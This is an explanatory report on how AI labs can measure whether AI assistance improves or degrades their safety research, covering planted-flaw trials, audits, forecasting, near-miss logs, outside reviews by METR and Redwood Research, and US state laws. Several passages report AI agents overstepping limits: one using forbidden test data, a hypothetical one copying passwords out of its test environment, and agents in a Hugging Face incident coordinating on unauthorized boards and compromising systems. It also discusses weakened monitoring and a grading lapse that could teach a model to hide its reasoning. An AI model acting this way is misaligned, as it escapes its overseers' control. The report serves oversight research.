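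The result may not carry over to newer code either. People wrote the code behind those incidents, while Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. If Claude tends to overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes, the reviewer will catch a smaller share of them than it did of people's mistakes. Anthropic could check this by repeating the test on incidents caused by Claude's code, although it would again have to wait for the incidents to happen.

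### Secure code and confident programmers

The older study mentioned earlier, in which people with AI assistance wrote less secure code, shows that quick feedback can mislead. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 of them to have an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, then a code-completion model, and the other 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the internet.

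| Task | Fully secure answers with AI | Fully secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Restrict access to files | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

On all five tasks, people with the AI assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to do worse. On the file task, people with insecure answers rated their trust in it at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for people with secure answers.

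One participant's experience suggests why. The assistant's code for signing a message did not run at first. The error message helped the participant find the missing line, and the code then passed the tests the participant wrote, but it was still insecure. The participant had learned quickly and accurately whether the code worked, but nothing about whether an attacker could forge a signature.

The statistical evidence for harm is weaker than the table suggests, because each person in the group without AI accounts for seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for experience, people with AI had about half the odds of giving a secure answer. The 95 percent interval, calculated from their figures, runs from 0.28 to 1.02 times the odds without AI, a range that just includes 1, or no effect. In that analysis, none of the differences on single tasks remained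 statistically significant after they corrected for testing several tasks.

Other research from the same period found less harm. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a C programming experiment where people using AI produced only about 10 percent more security bugs. It also cites a repeat of an earlier test of AI code suggestions, which found that 27 percent were insecure, down from 37 percent.

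These results all concern tools that are years out of date. Many people at Anthropic believe that Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. But they were judging general quality, and their everyday experience could mislead them about security, as it misled the participant with the signing task. Showing whether AI still makes code less secure, or people too confident in it, would require a new randomized trial with current agents and security tests hidden from the programmers.

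### A year without a detected breach

A lab learns least from the absence of a detected breach. As the calculation on rare failures showed, a clean record is weak evidence when failures are rare and often stay hidden. It is weaker still when intruders are trying to avoid notice, and the most capable ones are probably the best at it. Software can also contain serious flaws for a long time without visible trouble. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source code that had survived decades of expert review and millions of hours of fuzzing.

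AI assistance can even improve a lab's security record by weakening its defenses. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an intruder gets into Larkfield's systems in a given year, and the lab's monitoring would detect 30 percent of intruders. The chance of a year without a detected breach is then 97 percent. If the lab's AI assistant rewrites the monitoring software and the new version detects only 10 percent of intruders, that chance rises to 99 percent. Larkfield's staff will probably notice no difference. If they do notice one, it is likely to be fewer alerts, which they could take as a sign that the assistant had made the lab safer.

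A lab can get faster feedback by hiring people to try to break in and recording whether anyone notices, much as a planted-flaw trial tests whether reviewers catch deliberate errors. This would quickly show which monitoring is weaker, at least against the kinds of attack the testers try.

A lab can therefore learn quickly how good its models are at producing valid proofs, confirming bugs, writing exploits and blocking known attacks. Choosing a specification, looking for logic bugs and judging whether a whole system is secure are closer to alignment work, because the results depend on human judgment or on flaws that nobody has found. Security researchers still have one advantage in these tasks, because a working exploit proves that a system is insecure. When a model lies in a simulated conversation, alignment researchers may disagree about whether it was deceiving anyone or playing a part.

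## Which measurements would show whether AI assistance helps or harms?

Larkfield, the invented lab, learns little from a year without visible failures, but it can collect better evidence. Some methods take minutes per project, and others take months of expert time. Each guards against some mistakes but not others, so a lab needs a combination.

### Deciding in advance what counts as success

Before an AI-assisted project begins, Larkfield's researchers can write down how and when they will judge it, and how likely they think it is to succeed. That would keep them from quietly switching to a more flattering measure, as Larkfield did when it reported its number of studies instead of its number of flaws. Comparing their forecasts with the results would also show whether their confidence is justified.

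A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability someone gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. People get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

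Suppose a researcher gives each of 20 AI-assisted studies a 90 percent chance of surviving a later audit, and 14 survive. Her Brier score is (14 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9²)/20, or 0.25, no better than if she had said 50 percent every time. If she had said 70 percent, she would have had a better score of 0.21. Zollo could only infer the bankers' overconfidence from ratings they gave years later, but a lab with dated forecasts could measure its researchers' overconfidence.

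This takes perhaps 15 minutes per project. Its main weakness is that somebody still has to find out whether each study was right. The score is also nearly useless for rare events. If 2 percent of projects contain a grave flaw, a researcher who correctly estimates a 2 percent chance every time will score 0.0196 on average, while one who always says 0 percent will score 0.0200. Choosing a measure in advance also doesn't guarantee that it is a good one.

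### Randomizing who uses AI, and when

If a lab flips a coin to decide which tasks people do with AI, then new staff, extra computing power and easier projects should affect both groups of tasks about equally. Randomization therefore keeps the lab from crediting its AI with improvements that came from something else.

Random assignment works only if people follow it. In METR's second trial, some developers withheld tasks and also left tasks unfinished after METR had assigned them to be done without AI. One developer finished none of their tasks in the group without AI. If people give up mostly on hard tasks, counting only the finished ones makes unassisted work look faster than it is.

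METR is considering three other kinds of experiment. It could run shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, so that more people follow the rules. It could give everyone a fixed task, as it later did in its pilot comparing two Claude models. Or it could randomize by person, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody could then hold back individual tasks, but more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more participants because developers differ so much.

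METR's remaining options don't use a control group. It could study records of how developers use AI, improve its questionnaires, or test what agents can do alone. Records are plentiful (Claude Code writes about 4 percent of the changes on GitHub, a site where developers share code), but people choose when to use AI, so the records have the same selection effect.

A lab can also randomize the date on which people get a new model. Larkfield could give the model to ten randomly chosen teams in January and to the other ten in April, then compare their work from January to March. Nobody would give up AI, so fewer people would object. But half of the teams would wait three months, and the comparison would show only how the new model differs from the old one. With 20 teams, Larkfield could detect only a large effect, and the early teams might share what they produce with the others.

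Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest comparing people alone, AI alone and people working with AI on the same tasks. They say such trials could show whether AI helps safety research as much as it helps research on making models more capable. Without this evidence, a lab may assume that benefits in one kind of research carry over to the other.

None of these designs solves outcome ambiguity. If Larkfield randomizes perfectly and then counts finished studies, it will get an unbiased estimate of AI's effect on the number of finished studies, but that number will include studies that reached wrong conclusions.

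### Asking better survey questions

Labs will probably keep using surveys because they are cheap. METR advises them to ask about the value of people's work instead of its speed, and to define value carefully. Its own survey asked the question in several ways. One version was how many months people would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another was how many copies of them, all without AI, their team would have to hire. METR designed two of its questions to get roughly the same answer, but people's answers to them differed noticeably. A lab that asks only one question therefore can't tell how much its result depends on the wording.

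METR also recommends surveying enough people and asking managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than people judging their own work. It wants to survey the same people repeatedly. Its respondents predicted that in March 2027 AI would multiply the value of their work by 2.5, and METR could compare that prediction with what they report then. A match would show that the respondents are consistent, but both numbers could still be too high.

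The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, but nobody had to pay. METR suggests actually taking AI away for a month from some of the people who answer such questions, so that the answers have consequences. If the lab chose those people at random, it would also have a randomized trial.

Better survey design can fix a badly worded question or an unrepresentative sample, but neither managers nor researchers can account for flaws they don't know about.

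### Planting flaws

A planted-flaw trial measures how often reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose Larkfield wants to know whether reviewers catch more mistakes with an AI assistant. It adds one serious flaw to copies of finished reports, such as an average that leaves out the failed runs. It then randomly assigns each report to a reviewer with the assistant or to one without it.

Say Larkfield wants to be able to distinguish a detection rate of 70 percent from one of 55 percent. With the earlier formula for comparing two proportions, a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, it needs

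n = [1.960 × √(2 × 0.625 × 0.375) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.55 × 0.45)]² / 0.15² ≈ 163

reports in each group, or 326 in all. At two hours per review, that is 652 hours of work, which eight people could do in about two weeks.

Waiting for real failures would have required at least 2,300 projects per group. The planted-flaw trial can be much smaller because every report in it contains a flaw, compared with only one or two in a hundred real projects. Larkfield also knows where each flaw is, so it doesn't have to wait for one to cause a failure.

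Larkfield finishes only 100 projects a year, so it would have to use old reports, split long ones into parts, or plant several flaws in each. Each extra flaw in the same report adds less information, because a reviewer who is careful or tired tends to be so for the whole report. With five flaws per report and a correlation of 0.1 between finding one flaw and finding another, Larkfield would need 163 × (1 + 4 × 0.1)/5, or about 46 reports per group. But reviewers might become suspicious of a report with five serious flaws.

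The trial also helps to estimate how many real flaws remain. If reviewers catch 70 percent of planted flaws and also find 14 real ones, there were probably about 14/0.7 = 20 real flaws, of which they missed about six. Without such an estimate, Larkfield's head of research couldn't tell whether her lab had few flaws or was just bad at finding them.

Larkfield would have to count false alarms too. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), an experiment on code that describes computer chips, AI reviewers rejected about a fifth of the correct designs. Larkfield should also keep the altered reports out of its real safety evidence and check that each planted flaw really is a flaw.

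### What planted-flaw trials have found

In a small trial reported in *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took a paper describing an AI agent's research, inserted errors that misrepresented its results, and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers had only the paper and the code. The other four also had the agent's full records and an AI auditor that could search them. The reviewers with the auditor found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each, while those without it found an average of 0.25, or one error in total.

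With four people per group, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The trial also can't separate the effects of the auditor and the records, because one group had both and the other had neither. Still, it is encouraging evidence that AI can help people check AI-assisted research. The trial also measured the errors people found instead of how helpful they thought the auditor was.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which runs a major AI conference, tested its AI reviewing system on published papers with planted errors. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the system caught significantly more of these errors than the underlying language model did by itself. The association also received 5,834 survey responses. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but their answers alone would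 not have shown whether the reviews caught errors.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), two systems built to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3 percent of the errors planted in them. A lab that judged these systems by how their reviews read might have missed this. A stronger system based on GPT-5.5 caught 81 percent of the errors in machine-learning papers but only 61 percent in astrophysics papers. So Larkfield can't rely on a detection rate from another field, and would need to run a trial on its own safety reports. No AI lab appears to have published such a trial of its staff's review of safety assessments.

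### Why planted flaws may be too easy

Planted flaws tend to be easier to find than natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, twelve models reviewed real bugs that language models had written and artificial ones that researchers had inserted into the same designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones, probably because an artificial bug often swaps one visible symbol for another, such as a plus for a minus, while a real one is in code that a model wrote to look right.

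*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) reports the same problem in fuzzing. Artificial bugs were significantly easier to find than real ones, partly because the tools that insert them put them in places the tools can already reach. People, similarly, can plant only the kinds of mistakes they can think of. Litvak's first set of planted errors was so basic that the AI reviewers found nearly all of them, and he had to make them subtler, often by deleting text.

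Planting easy flaws makes reviewers look better than they are, and it can reverse the comparison between reviewers with and without AI. Suppose reviewers with AI catch 80 percent of inserted mistakes but only 30 percent of omissions, while reviewers without it catch 55 percent of both. If four fifths of the planted flaws are inserted mistakes, the AI group catches 70 percent of all flaws and the other group 55 percent. But if four fifths of the real flaws are omissions, the AI group catches only 40 percent of them while the other group still catches 55 percent, so the assistant does harm.

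Larkfield could reduce this problem by reusing flaws it has found in its own work, as Anthropic did when it ran its code reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents. It could also report the results separately for each type of flaw. Reusing old flaws still leaves out any type that nobody at the lab has noticed. Reviewers may be unusually alert if they suspect a trial, so Larkfield should mix the altered reports into their ordinary work.

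### Auditing finished work

Larkfield could look for real flaws by having experts re-examine a random sample of its finished studies several months later. The experts should have had no part in the studies and should not know which ones used AI. The delay gives later research time to expose problems, and random selection keeps the lab from checking only studies that already look suspicious.

The auditors need the full records of each study. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites the experiment in which auditors with only the manuscript did barely better than chance. Queen and colleagues found a similar difference for AI auditors. They took 50 claims from an agent's research and exaggerated the results in half of them. They scored auditors on a scale that counts both missed errors and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.97 with the agent's well-organized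 records and 0.27 with only the report.

Experts also disagree with one another. Kirgis and colleagues report that the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Severity is hard to agree on too. In *To Err Is Human*, an AI checker and human reviewers each marked which of 263 confirmed mistakes were substantive. At least one of them marked 100 mistakes, and both marked 62 of those. Larkfield should therefore have two experts audit each study separately to see how much the verdict depends on the auditor.

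Auditing 30 studies would take 960 hours of expert time if two experts each spent two eight-hour days on every study. An audit of that size also can't distinguish a 1 percent rate of grave flaws from a 2 percent rate. Even if the auditors never miss a flaw and find none in the 30 studies, the true rate could be as high as 9.5 percent, using a one-sided 95 percent confidence bound. Audits are better at measuring common errors, such as conclusions that go further than the data.

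Auditors may also recognize AI-written reports from their style, or share the field's mistaken assumptions.

### Repeating an analysis another way

For the few analyses that a release decision depends on, Larkfield could have another developer's model, or people working without AI, repeat them from the raw data. This is meant to catch errors that come from relying on a single model.

Asking the same model again is much less useful. When Litvak ran the leading models three times on the same papers, the extra runs found no additional errors. Another developer's model is a better check, but the two models' errors are still far from independent. Suppose Larkfield's model and a competitor's each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be wrong only 1.2 percent of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which Hossain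 and colleagues measured among three leading models, it would be wrong 6.6 percent of the time.

The most useful results are the disagreements. In this example, the two models would disagree on about 8 percent of questions, and people could concentrate on those. Agreement is much less informative, particularly if Larkfield gave both models the same instructions and data.

People working without AI are less likely to share a model's peculiar errors, but they are slow and may be out of practice. METR expects experiments that include work without AI to become more expensive as AI improves, because doing the same tasks by hand will take comparatively more effort. A lab that wants to keep using people to check AI-assisted work will have to give some of its researchers regular practice at working without AI. Even then, those researchers may make the same assumptions as the people who designed the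 original study.

### Using questions with known answers

Much alignment work has no known right answer to check against, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes two ways to get one. Researchers could give non-experts tasks that only experts can judge, and see whether AI assistance helps the non-experts reach the right answer. Or they could use finished research that is too recent to be in a model's training data. For example, Larkfield could give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from the first half of a completed project, have it continue the work, and compare its conclusions with what the researchers later found.

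Bowkis and colleagues suggest several further tests:

- Non-experts could use AI to work on finished research problems in teams with different structures and review methods, to see which arrangement most often leads to the right result.
- One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, while another team tries to find them with AI assistance.
- Agents could predict sets of related events, to see whether they combine connected evidence correctly.

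In the last test, an agent might think that each of ten findings has a 90 percent chance of holding up. The chance that all ten hold up is 35 percent (0.9¹⁰) if the findings are independent, but it could be as high as 90 percent if they all depend on one assumption. Agents would need to tell such cases apart in a safety assessment, and researchers could use the Brier score to check whether they can.

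Some published experiments come close to these proposals. Kirgis and colleagues, six of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested agents on two unpublished papers in what they call a shadow evaluation. This gave useful evidence that the agents were not ready to do such research alone, but it didn't test whether they would have helped the human authors. Epoch AI ran a similar test with an unseen training method. Queen and colleagues hid errors in a paper, though people chose the errors. Nobody appears to have published results from the proposed study of team structures.

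Tests based on finished research go out of date once the answers are in newer models' training data, as probably happened in Epoch AI's test. Researchers could test older models, whose training data includes less of this research, but those models are less like the ones a lab uses. Finished projects are also a biased sample because they exclude projects that people couldn't finish. The original researchers may also have been wrong, which would make the answer key wrong.

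### Recording failures and near misses

People are more likely to report AI successes than failures. METR (2026) notes that this bias makes it hard to generalize from reports of what AI has contributed to research. Larkfield could counter the bias with a shared log in which staff record what they were using AI for, what went wrong, how they found the problem and what would have happened if they hadn't.

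Queen and colleagues describe an incident that would belong in such a log. While building a model to predict the effects of changes in proteins, their agent downloaded test data that they had told it not to use. An AI auditor traced the problem to a particular round of the research. The team restored a version saved before the download, tightened its controls and repeated the work. Without the discovery, the agent's results would have been misleading. Another company's agent had also found the test answers online, so the problem was not limited to one system.

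*Categorizing errors in high-reliability organizations* explains that industries such as aviation and nuclear power treat near misses as early warnings. But a study of nurses at one Chinese hospital, *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, concluded that learning from them was much more difficult than expected, though the study relied heavily on participants' memories and self-reports.

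A log contains only the near misses that somebody noticed, so a rising count may just mean that people have become better at reporting. Larkfield should also record how much work it did. If it logs 4 near misses in 40 projects one year and 12 in 120 the next, the rate has stayed at 10 percent.

### Learning from a single serious incident

A lab may have only one serious incident to learn from. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) discusses two ways for organizations to learn more from rare events. They can study each event in more detail and from several points of view, or simulate experiences they didn't have.

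Suppose one of Larkfield's agents tries to copy passwords out of its test environment, and a network rule written for another purpose happens to block it. Larkfield could interview the researcher who set the task, the engineer on duty and the person who wrote the rule. It should interview them separately, before they discuss the incident, and ask each what they saw, what they believed at the time and why they think the attempt failed. If one person credits the lab's security and another credits luck, the lab can look for evidence that would settle which is right.

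Larkfield could next restore the agent to its state just before the incident and run it 200 times in a sealed copy of the environment, without the network rule, to see what could have happened. If the agent tries to copy the passwords in 30 of those runs, the incident was not a fluke. If other safeguards stop only six of the 30 attempts, the lab was depending on the network rule, which nobody had intended as a safeguard.

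Both methods have limits. Ten accounts of one incident are still evidence about one incident, and March and colleagues distinguish between agreeing on an interpretation and reaching a correct one. Larkfield's staff might agree on an overly simple explanation because they want to return to work. The simulation's value depends on how closely it copies the original environment, and an agent that recognizes the copy may behave differently in it.

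Rare successes deserve the same treatment. Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira (2009), in *Experiencing the Improbable*, include beneficial events among the unusual ones that organizations have to interpret. If an agent makes a brilliant discovery about alignment, Larkfield should ask how many similar attempts failed and whether the agent can do it again.

### Letting conclusions expire

Every conclusion about AI assistance should include the model, the task and the date. When Larkfield changes its model, it should treat the old conclusion as a guess until it repeats at least a small test. This would prevent the lab from trusting a new model because of an old one's record, and from keeping a ban that made sense only for an earlier model.

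A newer model isn't necessarily better at a particular job. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59 of the 100 planted errors, and the newer Opus 4.8 caught 52. The gap is too small to show that Opus 4.8 is worse, but the result gives no reason to assume it is better. Litvak also notes that some developers update a model without changing its name, and that the commercial reviewing tools he tested didn't show their versions. The date of the test may then be the lab's only clue that the model has changed.

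Retesting conclusions takes much more work than labeling them. With 50 reports per group, a planted-flaw trial could reliably detect a drop in the detection rate from 70 to about 42 percent, but not a smaller one. Larkfield might therefore miss a moderate decline with every new model. It could also waste effort retesting conclusions that still hold. A reasonable compromise is to start by retesting the conclusions that would do the most damage if they were wrong.

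### Can a lab in a hurry afford this?

An obvious objection is that measurement slows down urgent work. If a dangerous model may be only months away, researchers might do more good by fixing known problems than by auditing old studies. The force of this objection depends on the cost, which varies a great deal. Suppose Larkfield has 50 researchers who each work 1,800 hours a year, or 90,000 hours in all. The costs might then look like this:

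| Practice | Main error it prevents | Staff hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Let conclusions expire | Applying an old model's record to a new one | 10, plus retests |
| Fix the measure and make a forecast | Redefining success afterward; unnoticed overconfidence | 25 |
| Randomize the date of access | Crediting AI for other changes | 40, plus delayed access for half the teams |
| Repeat ten key analyses with another developer's model | Errors peculiar to one model | 80 |
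| Record failures and near misses | Remembering only successes | 200 |
| Re-audit 30 random studies | Mistaking a convincing report for a correct one | 960 |
| Run a planted-flaw trial | Mistaking undetected flaws for an absence of flaws | 980 |
| Repeat ten key analyses without AI | Errors shared by several models | 1,200 |

The first five practices take about 355 hours, or 0.4 percent of the researchers' time, and all eight take about 4 percent. These numbers are invented, but Chan and colleagues rank measures by effort in a similar order. They consider staff surveys straightforward and say that recording attempts by AI to undermine research takes somewhat more effort. Going back to count defects in AI-generated work is the most demanding of the measures they propose for studying oversight.

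A lab under time pressure has little reason to skip the practices that take little effort. It has more reason to postpone some of the demanding ones, although those are also the ones that reveal hidden flaws. It could run a smaller planted-flaw trial on the type of report that matters most for its next release, and accept that the trial would detect only large differences. It should start the easier practices immediately, because nobody can make an honest forecast after seeing the result or randomize access to a model that everyone already has.

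## Who can check a lab's verdict on its own models?

The people who run planted-flaw trials and audits make many choices, such as which flaws to plant and which mistakes count as serious. If Larkfield makes all of those choices, it is grading a product it sells.

The people grading the product may also have chosen it. A research director who moved 50 people's work onto AI agents would find it awkward to report that the work got worse, and she may be able to avoid doing so if she never defined success. Suppose the assistant reviews the code that guards Larkfield's model files. She can say that it catches what people miss if it finds twelve flaws, or that the lab's AI-written code is clean if it finds none. Neither result is evidence for the assistant, because no result would have counted against it.

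But a lab's interests don't always favor praising its model. A large speedup helps Anthropic sell Claude, but it can also oblige the company to write more comprehensive risk reports, which its safety policy requires if it is no longer confident that its models can't automate research. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment of Anthropic, read that assessment as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders therefore can't correct for a lab's bias by assuming that it always overstates what its models can do.

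### The case for letting labs judge themselves

Most of the relevant data is available only to insiders. They know which projects the lab abandoned, and they can rerun an experiment that looks odd. They also have the expertise to tell a strange result from a broken test. An outsider has to ask for records without knowing which ones exist.

Labs have also published unfavorable findings about themselves. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside reading of the company's report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to block dangerous requests. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let graders see some models' private reasoning during training, which could teach a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI's analysis found reassuring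 evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. An outside reviewer mostly agreed in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

These disclosures are good evidence of candor, but candor is a weak defense against superstitious learning because a lab can disclose only the problems it has noticed. An honest report written in the months before Anthropic noticed the gap in its classifiers would have left it out.

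Outsiders can also find problems that insiders have missed. METR had a staff member spend three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. A lab can check such a finding by repeating the attack, so it doesn't have to trust the outsiders' judgment.

### A survey of sixteen people

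The most detailed public example of an outsider checking a lab's reasoning is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It examines Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic was again relying on its staff's impressions of its own model, though on a different question from whether AI assistance improves safety research.

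METR used public evidence, including Anthropic's risk report, the Opus 4.6 system card and METR's own tests of Claude models. Anthropic also gave it nonpublic material:

- the survey questions and details of how the company had followed up on the answers
- an internal review of the risk report
- some results from monitoring for faster AI research
- examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes.

METR also had material from an earlier review: five passages that Anthropic had removed from another public report, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

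METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show it. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own test results and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

METR mainly criticized the survey's most important question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 1 percent. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people write in any percentage.

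Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them, and four then agreed that the chance was below 50 percent. The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected to that statement and expected Anthropic to correct it.

Following up only with people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody pressures them. Suppose 12 of 16 employees at Larkfield think a danger is unlikely and four think it is likely, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. Six people will tick "likely", three of them by mistake. If the lab follows up with those six, it will correct all three mistakes. It won't find the person who mistakenly ticked "unlikely", so it will count three worried employees instead of four. METR had no reason to think that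 Anthropic had pressed its staff hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR also argued that ruling out full automation isn't enough, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction. The survey's wording may also have influenced answers, since it referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

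Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or removed sensitive information from it, but did neither. A veto can distort the public record even if a lab rarely uses it. If four out of ten reviews are critical and labs block two of those, six of the eight published reviews will be favorable, or 75 percent instead of 60. METR had some protection because Anthropic let it say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if none appeared.

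The review took two months, and METR (2026) published it in May. It did not cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. An outside check can therefore come too late, like Larkfield's verdicts on models it no longer uses.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had more access, but a narrower task, when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI invited the three investigators for two days in late July 2026 and twice more in August, for six days in total. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI requested the question of whether the cybersecurity test had itself contributed to the misbehavior.

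The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, although agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The agreement also excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

Just before the investigation began, METR published a description of the access a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes that description. The investigators got only part of the access METR described.

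| What METR says a full investigation needs | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5 percent of the agents, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Ability to search the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
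| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also edited the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it the credits for its AI analysts.

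Critics objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates and ruled out the most important questions, and that nobody in another industry would call such an investigation independent. OpenAI could also refuse to invite the investigators next time if it disliked what they wrote. Some critics thought METR should have withdrawn publicly once it was clear that the agents had begun coordinating before the period it could study properly.

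The investigators acknowledge part of this, writing that they knew a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their claims about the seven questions. They add that OpenAI answered questions openly and supplied much more data after the first set proved incomplete.

The findings were hardly flattering to OpenAI, which is some defense of the investigation. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post by Zvi Mowshowitz on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, compares them with OpenAI's own report on the same incident. Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained little about the company's decisions or safety culture, while the outsiders' report shocked him. That is one reader's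 reaction, but it suggests that even a restricted outside investigation can add a lot to a lab's own account. The restrictions matter most for what the investigators couldn't study, so readers can't infer from their report that the incident was isolated or that OpenAI has fixed its cause.

### Who checks the outsiders?

Reviewers who see more of a lab's evidence can't always publish more of it. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic removed nothing from the review. METR saw far more when it assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish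 its main conclusions, though readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI. The evaluator METR depends on labs' cooperation, though not on their fees, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The field is also small. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, investigated OpenAI and tested both companies' monitoring, often with Redwood Research. If METR makes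 a mistaken assumption, several of these checks could be wrong for the same reason.

Anthropic has pledged to host outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and so has OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge.

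None of these reviews measured whether AI assistance makes a lab's safety work better or worse. Greenblatt has called for outsiders to survey lab staff, which would remove some of the pressure on their answers but wouldn't reveal the flaws they have missed. An outside group could instead plant the flaws in Larkfield's reports, assign the reviewers at random and keep the answer key. Larkfield would supply the reports and help make the flaws realistic. Secrecy should be less of an obstacle here than in METR's assessment of acceleration, because publishing a detection rate of, say, 55 percent would do almost nothing to help competitors build a better model.

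### What the law requires

Three US states have passed laws on the safety of the most capable models. All three place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
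| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes, including anonymous internal reporting |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

A safety framework explains how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Illinois also requires a report with each major new model. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the report must summarize the developer's risk assessments and state how involved outside evaluators were. A developer that involved none could presumably comply by saying so.

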